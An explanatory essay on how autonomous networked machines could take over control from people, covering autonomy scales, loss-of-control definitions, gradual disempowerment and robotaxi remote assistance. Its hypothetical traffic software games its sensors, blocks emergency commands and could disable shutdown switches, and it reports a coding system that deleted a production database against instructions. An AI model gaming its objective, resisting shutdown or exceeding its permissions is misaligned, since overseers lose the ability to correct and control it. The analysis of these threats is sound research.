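# Whether and when autonomous machines could take over control from humans in networked systems

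## What does it mean for a machine to be in control?

Autonomous machines choose their own actions within some task, without asking a person each time. A robotaxi drives through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. Relays in a power grid disconnect a damaged line before an operator could read the alarm, and a rover on Mars steers around rocks without waiting for radio commands, which take minutes to arrive from Earth. Many of these machines also belong to a network, through which they get new software and orders from a central server or exchange messages with one another. Whether such machines could one day take over control from people, and how soon, depends heavily on what "control" means. People use the word for several things, and a machine can have one without the others.

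In the foreword to *Artificial intelligence: When do machines take over?*, the philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer (2020) lists self-steering cars, aircraft and drones alongside traffic and energy systems and robots that explore distant planets as examples of "a networked world of intelligent systems". He therefore needs a definition of intelligence that fits both a drone and a power grid. He rejects the traditional definition, the simulation of intelligent human thinking, on the grounds that nobody has defined intelligent human thinking and that the definition makes people the standard for things that work quite differently. Following Einstein, who defined time as what a clock measures, he offers a working definition: "A system is called intelligent when it can solve problems independently and ..." Its degree of intelligence depends on its autonomy, the complexity of the problem and the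 efficiency of the procedure for solving it.

By this definition, a thermostat is slightly intelligent because it works on its own, though only on a trivial problem. A car is more intelligent the better it can reach a given destination on its own. The definition also applies to systems larger than a single machine. Mainzer compares intelligent infrastructure to a swarm of animals, whose abilities arise from the interaction of many members, and he also counts a factory that largely organises its own production as intelligent. "Networked intelligent system" can therefore mean any set of connected machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world, from a robotaxi fleet to a power grid.

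The definition is weaker as a guide to control because it doesn't account for who chose the problem. In the opening scene of Mainzer's introduction, the narrator tells a car where to go, then drinks coffee and reads the newspaper while it heads for the motorway. The car does all the driving, but the narrator is still in charge in one valid sense, having chosen the destination.

### The control loop

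Engineers use "control" in a narrow sense. A controller measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again to see whether the action worked.

A thermostat is about the simplest case. The device subtracts the measured temperature, *y*, from the target temperature, *r*, to get the error, *e* = *r* − *y*. It then follows a rule, such as switching the boiler on when *e* rises above 0.5 °C and off when *e* falls below −0.5 °C. With the dial at 20 °C and the room at 19.4 °C, the error is 0.6 °C and the boiler starts. When the room reaches 20.6 °C, the error is −0.6 °C and the boiler stops. This is a loop because the device keeps checking the temperature. A timer that runs the boiler for an hour every morning also acts, but it doesn't check the temperature, so it will go on heating in a heatwave. The loop doesn't determine *r*, which a person sets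 with the dial.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, has the same structure. A driver who selects a two-second gap at 30 metres per second is asking for 60 metres. If the radar measures 52 metres, the software brakes or eases off the throttle. It repeats this check many times a second.

But driving as a whole is a stack of such loops. The engineering association SAE International, whose vocabulary car makers and policymakers use, follows the psychologist John Michon in dividing driving into three kinds of effort. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), operational effort means split-second corrections to steering and speed. Tactical effort covers decisions about manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to travel, and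 by which route. Each loop gets its target from the one outside it. The choice of lane sets the target for the steering loop, and the choice of destination determines which turns are worth making in the tactical loop. One way to judge how much a machine controls is therefore to ask how far out in this stack its decisions reach.

### Automation, autonomy and authority

That still leaves out what happens when a person objects. Three words help here.

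Automation means a machine carries out a task, using rules or a trained model, without a person performing each step. Autonomy is how far the machine chooses its own actions within that task without asking a person. Authority belongs to whoever's decision prevails when the machine and a person disagree.

These three properties vary separately, so a more capable machine does not necessarily have more authority. A microwave oven that cuts out whenever somebody opens the door has almost no autonomy, yet its owner cannot overrule it on this point. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, has more autonomy but less authority. It tracks nearby aircraft and works out an escape manoeuvre without human help, but except on some models such as the Airbus A350, it only advises the pilots and does not fly the manoeuvre (Inagaki, 2018). Pilots may even decline the advice when they have a clear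 reason, for instance if the system tells them to descend when they are already low. Inagaki connects this limit on the system's authority with human-centred automation, a school of design which holds that people and not machines should have the final say.

SAE International "strongly discourage[s]" the everyday use of the word "control" because it is ambiguous. Someone who says "the driver does not have control" may mean only that the driver isn't steering, but a listener could think that people have lost all authority over the car. SAE prefers to specify who performs which part of the driving. That is sensible for an engineering standard, but it sets aside whether people still have authority over the machine, which is what those worried about a takeover want to know.

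### Three ways of grading autonomy

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from the sea floor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. They graded the division of labour in ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

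1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
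7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5 the machine waits for approval, so a distracted operator brings it to a halt, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. From level 7 the person can no longer stop the action beforehand, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out. The ladder therefore measures permission up to level 6 and information after that, which makes a single number from it harder to interpret than it looks.

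*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system is described by four separate levels instead of a single rank. In most airliners, the collision-avoidance system TCAS is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, but it only recommends a decision and leaves the action to the pilots. The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate, judging each choice mainly by its effect on the people who still work with the system. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can burden the operator with new coordination.

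The third scale applies only to road vehicles and is by far the best known to the public. SAE International sorts driving features into six levels by who drives, who watches the road, and who responds when something goes wrong.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | A person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system handles steering or speed; the driver does the rest and supervises |
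| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed; the driver supervises continually |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop without help |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever a typically skilled person could |

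Levels 1 and 2 automate some or all of the operational loop, the innermost of the stacked loops, and Levels 3 to 5 automate both the operational and the tactical loop. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must respond when something fails. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no limits on where and when the system can drive.

Mainzer writes that engineers have precisely defined the degree of a vehicle's independence. The definitions are precise, but SAE International warns that no complete set of tests could establish a car's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, which reflects what the designers intended. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the one ready to take over. The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), replaces the short names with plainer descriptions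 (Level 4 becomes "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk") and adds that the document is not a safety standard. The rewording addresses a real complaint. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found a gap between what the taxonomy covers and what these people understand and need. They also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to propose.

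### Grading a robotaxi

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates robotaxis in American cities. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to*, places these cars at Level 4 on the SAE scale. They also score high on all four functions, at least for manoeuvres. Each car's sensors gather the information, and its software interprets the scene, picks a gap in traffic and turns the wheel.

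Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels give a less clear result. Nobody approves an ordinary lane change or has time to object to it, so the car is at level 7 or above. It is at level 7 if a screen shows the passenger every manoeuvre, and at level 8 if the record sits on a server until an engineer asks for it. But robotaxis can also call on remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer questions from the vehicle, usually without steering it. If the software determines when to call, that part of the arrangement looks like level 9, though in practice this may mean a car asking about a blocked street. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* describes remote assistance as information or advice to a driverless vehicle, as opposed to remote driving, in which a person takes over the steering and brakes. In the ten levels, advice only goes from the computer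 to the person, so the assistance itself has no level.

None of these grades establishes who set the goal. SAE International excludes strategic decisions from the driving task because the user makes them. But it notes that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, for purposes that the user defines, and the "user" in that case is the dispatcher, not the passenger. A car that goes where its rider says and a car that repositions itself across town to meet predicted demand can both be Level 4. Only the tenth of Sheridan and Verplank's levels comes close to addressing who sets the goal, because at that level the computer decides whether the job is worth doing.

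SAE International's levels also give little information about who can overrule the car. At Level 3, SAE expects the system to give up driving when the person behind the wheel asks, because that person may have noticed a fault that the software does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. Level 4 includes cars that give the people inside very different amounts of authority. Some can delay handing over control. For example, a car in a tightly packed high-speed convoy may leave the convoy first, since a human driver might not manage the small gaps safely. Other Level 4 cars have no provision for a human driver, and a passenger may have only an emergency lever, with the software still deciding how to stop after it is pulled.

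All three scales describe one system and the people who deal with it, so they don't account for the number of systems. For example, a thousand Level 4 cars are still rated Level 4.

### What a network adds

A fleet differs from a thousand separate cars partly because all its cars run the same software. Human drivers each have their own good and bad habits, whereas the fleet's cars respond to a given situation in much the same way. A few designers' choices therefore affect how the cars behave at every junction they pass through.

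With a remote update, a company can change those choices for every car in the fleet, and passengers may never notice that the cars drive differently. Whoever can send the update therefore holds much of the authority over the fleet, but the grading of a single vehicle does not take that party into account.

Central dispatch moves the outermost loop of driving, which decides where to go, off the vehicle. In SAE International's terms, a dispatching entity puts driverless vehicles into service by switching on their driving systems, and software can do this for many vehicles, each making many trips a day. The people or programs running the fleet may also authorise each trip and arrange remote help. If an operator replaces its human dispatchers with a program, each car keeps the same SAE level, but machines now decide where all the cars go as well as how they get there. Mainzer's definition fits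 this case better than the SAE scale because it can apply to the whole fleet.

The subtlest change comes from messages between machines. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, Inagaki explains, their units exchange information so that if one advises its pilots to climb, the other advises descending. The advice arrives 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. The rules still allow a pilot to refuse the advice, or do the opposite, if there is a clear reason. But by then the other crew is following the matching advice, and Inagaki calls such a refusal extremely dangerous. The pilot has the same authority as in an aircraft flying alone, but it is much harder to use.

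## What would count as a takeover?

"Takeover" suggests that control has gone to someone or something that was never meant to have it, and that getting it back will be hard. It would be odd to use the word just because a pilot can't safely refuse the collision-avoidance system's advice. The designers built the system to prevent collisions, the pilots want the same thing, and regulators could order its removal if they lost confidence in it. Much of what people fear from autonomous machines involves either control that was never intended or control that is hard to recover, but not both.

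The ordinary case is delegation, in which people hand decisions to a machine but keep the ability to take them back. A passenger who gives a robotaxi an address and then reads the newspaper has delegated the driving.

Effective control is people's ability to notice what a system is doing, change it in time, and keep the change in place. When people lose effective control, they remain formally in charge but cannot change the outcome in time. This can happen even if the machine has no aims of its own. For example, a faulty pump controller can flood a basement while the only engineer who knows the password is on a plane.

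Entrenched dependence builds up more slowly. People could in principle take decisions back from machines, but doing so has become prohibitively difficult. For example, a port's cranes may have run without drivers for twenty years. The port authority is still free to return to manual cranes, but the cabs and the drivers are gone.

Human capture means that an attacker, company or state gains control of a system through its machines. The machines may work perfectly the whole time while serving that party's purposes.

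In a machine-led takeover, an AI system gains control that people did not grant, uses it for aims they did not set, and keeps it despite their efforts to take it back. A takeover requires all three. An AI system that exceeds its permissions to finish its user's task has not taken over, because it is still pursuing the user's aim.

### Four tests

We can start to tell these situations apart by asking what the system's aim is and who set it. An aim here is an outcome that a system keeps working towards when circumstances change, and the system doesn't have to be conscious to have one. For example, a thermostat's aim is to keep the room at the temperature set on its dial.

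To overrule a machine, people must also notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm happens. An operator who needs two minutes to notice a fault, three to decide what to do and ten to reach the switch cannot stop a machine that does its damage in fifteen minutes or less.

People may be able to overrule a machine's individual decisions but unable to end its role without unacceptable losses, so the ability to end its role needs a separate test. A hospital could overrule its scheduling software every day and still be unable to run a ward without it. Which losses are acceptable is a matter of judgement and depends on who would suffer them.

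The remaining test is how widespread the change is and how long it lasts. It helps little in identifying the cause, but it distinguishes a takeover from an incident. For example, a program that pursues its own aim at one road junction for ten minutes has caused only an incident.

| Situation | Who set the aim? | Can people overrule in time? | Can they withdraw the machine's role at a bearable cost? | How wide and lasting? |
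|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The people in charge | Yes, or they agreed beforehand not to | Yes | As wide and lasting as they choose |
| Loss of effective control | The people in charge | No | Usually, once they reach the machine | Often local and brief |
| Entrenched dependence | The people in charge, at least at first | Often, one decision at a time | No | Usually wide and lasting |
| Human capture | The attacker, company or state | The rightful operators cannot | Varies | Lasts while the captor keeps access |
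| Machine-led takeover | The AI system | No | No, because the system prevents it | Wide and lasting |

A case can fit two rows at once or move from one to another. For instance, an attacker has more leverage over a system that its owners can't switch off without serious harm.

### One rejected command

Suppose a city runs its 600 junctions with one piece of software. An ambulance will reach the main avenue in four minutes, so an operator orders the lights there to stay green. The screen shows "command rejected" and the lights carry on as before. Every junction has a roadside cabinet with a switch that puts the lights on fixed timers, but the nearest technician is 25 minutes away. The operator can't overrule the software in time, whatever the reason for the rejection, but the results of the other three tests depend on that reason.

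The traffic software may be ignoring emergency commands because of a bug. In that case, last night's update changed the format of those commands, and the software discards any it can't read. It still works as the city intended in other respects, keeping traffic moving. Technicians can put the junctions on timers and reinstall the old version, though this will cause traffic jams for a day. The city has lost effective control, but only for that day.

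In a case of human capture, a hacker has stolen an administrator's password, locked the operators out and demanded a ransom. The software now carries out the hacker's commands because it accepts commands from whoever has the password. The city can still fall back on the timers if the hacker can't reach the cabinets, but it may have to use them for weeks while it works out how the hacker got in.

A case involving a contract is harder to classify. Ten years ago the city council leased the software from a company and agreed that only the company may change the priority rules, which favour delivery firms that pay a fee. The operator's command breaks those rules, and the company takes two days to approve an exception. Because the council agreed to this aim, the arrangement is formally delegation, and the operator ranks below the contract. But if leaving the contract would cost €40 million and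 take three years, because the city has let its own signal engineers go, the arrangement is entrenched dependence. If the company starts using its position to get things the council never agreed to, the arrangement moves towards human capture, though the code could be identical in all three cases.

Finally, the software might have an aim that people did not set. Suppose its developers trained it to reduce delays, but it came to pursue a low reading on the delay sensors instead. Emergency commands raise the reading, so it blocks them. If technicians drive round with the keys to the cabinets and have all 600 junctions on timers by midnight, there has been no takeover. A takeover would require the software to keep control of the lights despite the technicians, for instance by disabling the switches beforehand.

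The operator sees the same two words on the screen in all four cases. One way to tell a bug from an independent aim is to block the behaviour and see whether the system gets the same result another way. If the cause is a bug in the command format, correcting the format ends the problem. A system with an aim of its own is likely to find another route. If engineers force the software to accept emergency commands, for example, it might cut each green phase short or log the ambulance as having already passed. The test isn't conclusive, because a second, unrelated bug could have the same effect.

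### Where published definitions draw the line

Researchers and policymakers mostly discuss these matters as "loss of control", a term that an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called "poorly defined to date". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who discuss it at length rarely establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when the bug stops the city from achieving its goals without helping anyone else achieve theirs.

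Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Under the contract, the council may be in control of its transport budget while its operator is not in control of one avenue. Whether a case counts as a loss of control can therefore depend on whose control is being assessed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts a loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that standard, the contract involves no loss of control, because the company's software does exactly what the company expects.

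The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a much stricter standard. Its definition requires one or more general-purpose AI systems to operate "outside of anyone's control", with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were costly but feasible. The 2026 definition includes such cases if the cost is extreme. Of the four traffic cases, only the software with its own aim could qualify, and only if it were a general-purpose system and the cabinet switches failed. The hacker's case doesn't qualify because the hacker is in control.

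In a footnote, the same report limits its analysis to "active" loss of control. It excludes the "passive" kind, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions that human control weakens, but includes cases where a person deliberately builds or instructs an AI system to undermine human control. Such cases blur the boundary between capture and takeover, because the person who releases the system may set its aim and then be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

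The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is looser, referring to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that under this wording, loss of control arguably already happens. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition excludes such an event because people easily regained control.

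Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, propose degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail for a cost estimate. They then graded these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction, the outcome of 4 of the 12 scenarios.

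The boundaries are set by monetary cost. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a United States government risk assessment, and the scale ends at $550 trillion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion of damage, so none of them is a Deviation. A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both, and the graph cannot show a change that is mild but permanent, which is what entrenched dependence often looks like. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy, and they leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. The grades also don't depend on who set the aim, so a blackout that costs $30 billion gets the same grade whether the cause was a malfunction or an AI system working against its operators.

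Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the Safety Report's definition and divides the "extremely costly" cases by cause, because different causes call for different responses. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally undermines human control; the other cases are accidental. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an adversary that adapts, he recommends escalating measures, from isolating parts of a network to shutting down the power supply.

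### Meaningful human control

Other work concerns responsibility. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but it came without a detailed theory. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply one that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

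They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if these had been different. They illustrate a failure with a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it gave the wrong answer when shown a husky in the snow.

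The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one designer or user of the system who properly understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. That person need not have been able to prevent the accident at the last moment. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot whose cockpit systems leave no way to avoid a collision in an emergency may be responsible for not having checked them beforehand, unless the fault lies with the engineers and inspectors the pilot had to rely on.

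One objection is that the tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They write that a system can satisfy the condition while disregarding its operator, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers or legislators. The leased traffic software might therefore pass because it follows rules that elected councillors approved, even though the ambulance would still be waiting. Anyone who thinks the operator's reasons were the relevant ones will say that it fails. The theory can't settle this disagreement about whose reasons are relevant.

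They also concede that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. More control may not always be better, either. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm (2022), who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

For the question of takeover, the bigger gap is that neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene while the machine is acting. An airbag can satisfy both, since it responds to the facts of the crash and to the driver's interest in surviving, and its engineers understand it well. Yet nobody could overrule it in the fraction of a second it takes to inflate. Few drivers mind, because they accepted this in advance and for one narrow purpose. Accepting the same arrangement for a whole city's traffic would be a much bigger step, so meaningful human control can't replace the tests of overruling and withdrawal.

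### Losing control with no seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and has done for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't ignore the population entirely. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue, and depend less on their citizens, as a sign of what happens when this need weakens.

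Suppose AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. They may keep the vote, but the state has less reason to heed them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI profits and shared out the money, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies that gain from replacing workers can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

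People could lose control to AI systems without any system planning it, and the outcome could be milder or harsher. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

One mechanism in the paper applies particularly well to machines such as the traffic system. When people expect a machine to take over a task, firms stop training workers to do it and workers stop learning it, which makes the machine harder to do without. This happened on a small scale in the city that let its signal engineers go.

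In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such accounts leave out most of what societies do when threatened. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and the path might branch or reverse. He relies on social theory and historical analogies, such as the history of weapons, in which he says people could choose which inventions to adopt. His case gives good grounds to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason it might fail, which is that strikes, protests and boycotts all work by withholding something that others need.

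One argument for calling this kind of dependence a takeover is that if people have permanently lost their say, it hardly matters to them whether anyone or anything meant it to happen. An account by Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, comes close to this view. It describes three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people, and in one of them, disenfranchisement, AI systems simply play the key role in determining humanity's future. A more sceptical view, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that people can't lose control because they never had it. This argument has some force for the world economy, which nobody steers as a whole, but much less for a set of traffic lights.

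Dependence alone is not a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A city with a ruinous contract does not meet this condition, because it can still save up for three years and leave. Some forms of dependence would meet it, and those could be as bad as anything an AI system might do on purpose.

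Even so, there is a practical reason to reserve "takeover" for cases in which a machine pursues and defends an aim that people did not set. Gruetzemacher classes over-dependence as accidental loss of control, for which his remedy is the circuit breaker. Cutting the connection stops machines that interact too fast for people to follow, but it works badly for dependence, because people lose a service they need. Reducing dependence takes spare capacity and trained staff, built up over years. If an AI system resists removal, people also have to find and contain it. The two problems can occur together. If a city can no longer run its junctions without the software, and the software later comes to pursue an aim of its own, it won't have to disable the switches in the cabinets, because the city can't use them and keep its junctions running.

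## Who is in control of a fleet of self-driving cars?

Robotaxi fleets raise the same questions on real streets as the imaginary city with the rejected command. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, so for much of the time nobody was in the car to notice a mistake.

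Several parties share control of these cars. The software on board makes the driving decisions. Remote assistants can help a car in difficulty. The company decides what software the cars run, which roads they use and whether they go out.

### One decision at a blocked junction

Suppose a Waymo car approaches a junction where a removal van has stopped in its lane. The sensors detect the van easily, but the software also has to work out whether the van is waiting for the lights or has broken down. The software then compares plans, such as waiting or steering round the van through the next lane. If one plan is clearly safe, the car carries it out without human involvement.

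If the scene is ambiguous, the software can request remote assistance. Much of the public detail about this assistance comes from letters to Edward Markey, a United States senator who questioned seven companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to ordinary dispatchers, who advise human drivers about things like an unusual road closure. In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants wait in a pool instead of watching particular cars, and the system matches each request with someone who is free and certified for that kind of question.

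The assistant reviews the scene and answers the question or suggests a path round the van. This takes "a matter of seconds" on average from request to answer. Very little of that is transmission time, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and McNamara writes that it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers.

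If an answer arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data and can reject it or delay acting on it. In one example Waymo published, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride across that route.

"Advice, not control" is a fair description when it comes to steering and braking. Waymo's nearest thing to remote driving is a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. But advice matters much more when a car can't resolve a question by itself. After a Waymo car hit a school pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in the traffic lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, found that a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and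 later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Motional, another of the seven companies, has a more formal version of the arrangement. According to its letter, the car stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if a person approves, except that the car can still refuse to carry out the approved plan. Either can therefore block a plan, and if they disagree, the car stays where it is.

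Tesla gives its remote assistants the most control. As a last resort, they can drive the car at up to 10 mph, but they can take over only once it has slowed to 2 mph or less. According to Tesla's letter, the car's software must also grant them access.

### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio could mean that the cars rarely need help, or that they need it often but briefly. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, which would settle the question, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey's office argues that the refusal hides how autonomous the cars are.

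Waymo argues that the number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed a car's driving plan, which avoids the problem. Waymo withheld that figure as well, calling it a trade secret. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have learned to get round such obstacles, though the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen.

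Markey's office also worries about delay. The companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a worst case of 500. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. Half a second hardly matters when a person is advising a car about a parked van, but it would if the car needed that person's help to avoid a collision. The companies all deny that their cars need such help.

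All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous suggestions. But in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils and sent an assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the assistant replied "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

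Markey's office wonders whether the assistant had a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local one, but this assistant was in Novi, Michigan. The more basic problem is that the car's ability to reject advice protects it only when its own sensors give it grounds to disagree. It can refuse a path with a cyclist in it, but it is much less able to detect a wrong answer when it requested help because it couldn't determine the answer itself.

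### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first sent a request for an assistant to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

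This time so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants could not keep up, and the delays added to the already bad congestion. As the outage went on, city officials urged residents to stay off the roads. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the outage might have cut the wireless links, that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants recommended, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests might have handled the overload badly. Waymo's account fits overload best, though it doesn't establish how well the sorting worked. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants treat each car as a separate case, they may spend their time on one that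 can't move until somebody frees the car in front.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company said this refined the confirmation checks to match its current scale.

This moved some authority from people to machines. A car that waits for a "yes" before it crosses in effect gives the assistant a veto, even though the cars had always been formally free to reject an assistant's advice. Since the update, the cars cross more of these junctions without checking with an assistant, so an assistant who would have objected has no chance to. Waymo has not published how many of the checks remain.

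People at Waymo made this change and could reverse it with another update, so it counts as delegation. It may have been the right decision. The cars could already handle a four-way stop, and a robotaxi that blocks a junction while it waits for confirmation can hold up an ambulance. Still, Waymo had other options, such as putting more assistants on duty or fewer cars on the road. Zoox, a robotaxi company with a similar system, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will add assistants or reduce the number of available cars. Waymo's change makes its cars need people less, which is the cheapest remedy for a fleet meant to grow fivefold.

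### How a backlog grows

The checks could work for years and then fail in an afternoon if the cars start sending requests more often. The request rates in this example are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret. If a request takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle 120 an hour, and 70 assistants can handle 8,400. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants are idle most of the time. If each car sends three, the total is 9,000, and the backlog grows by 600 every hour.

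After one hour, 600 requests are waiting. The assistants clear 140 a minute, so the next car to request help will wait a little over four minutes. After two hours, the wait is more than eight minutes, which is a long time for a car to be stopped in a junction.

More generally, if *N* cars each send *r* requests an hour and a request takes *s* seconds, the fleet needs at least *N* × *r* × *s* / 3,600 assistants to keep up. At 30 seconds per request, this gives:

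| Cars | Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 25 |
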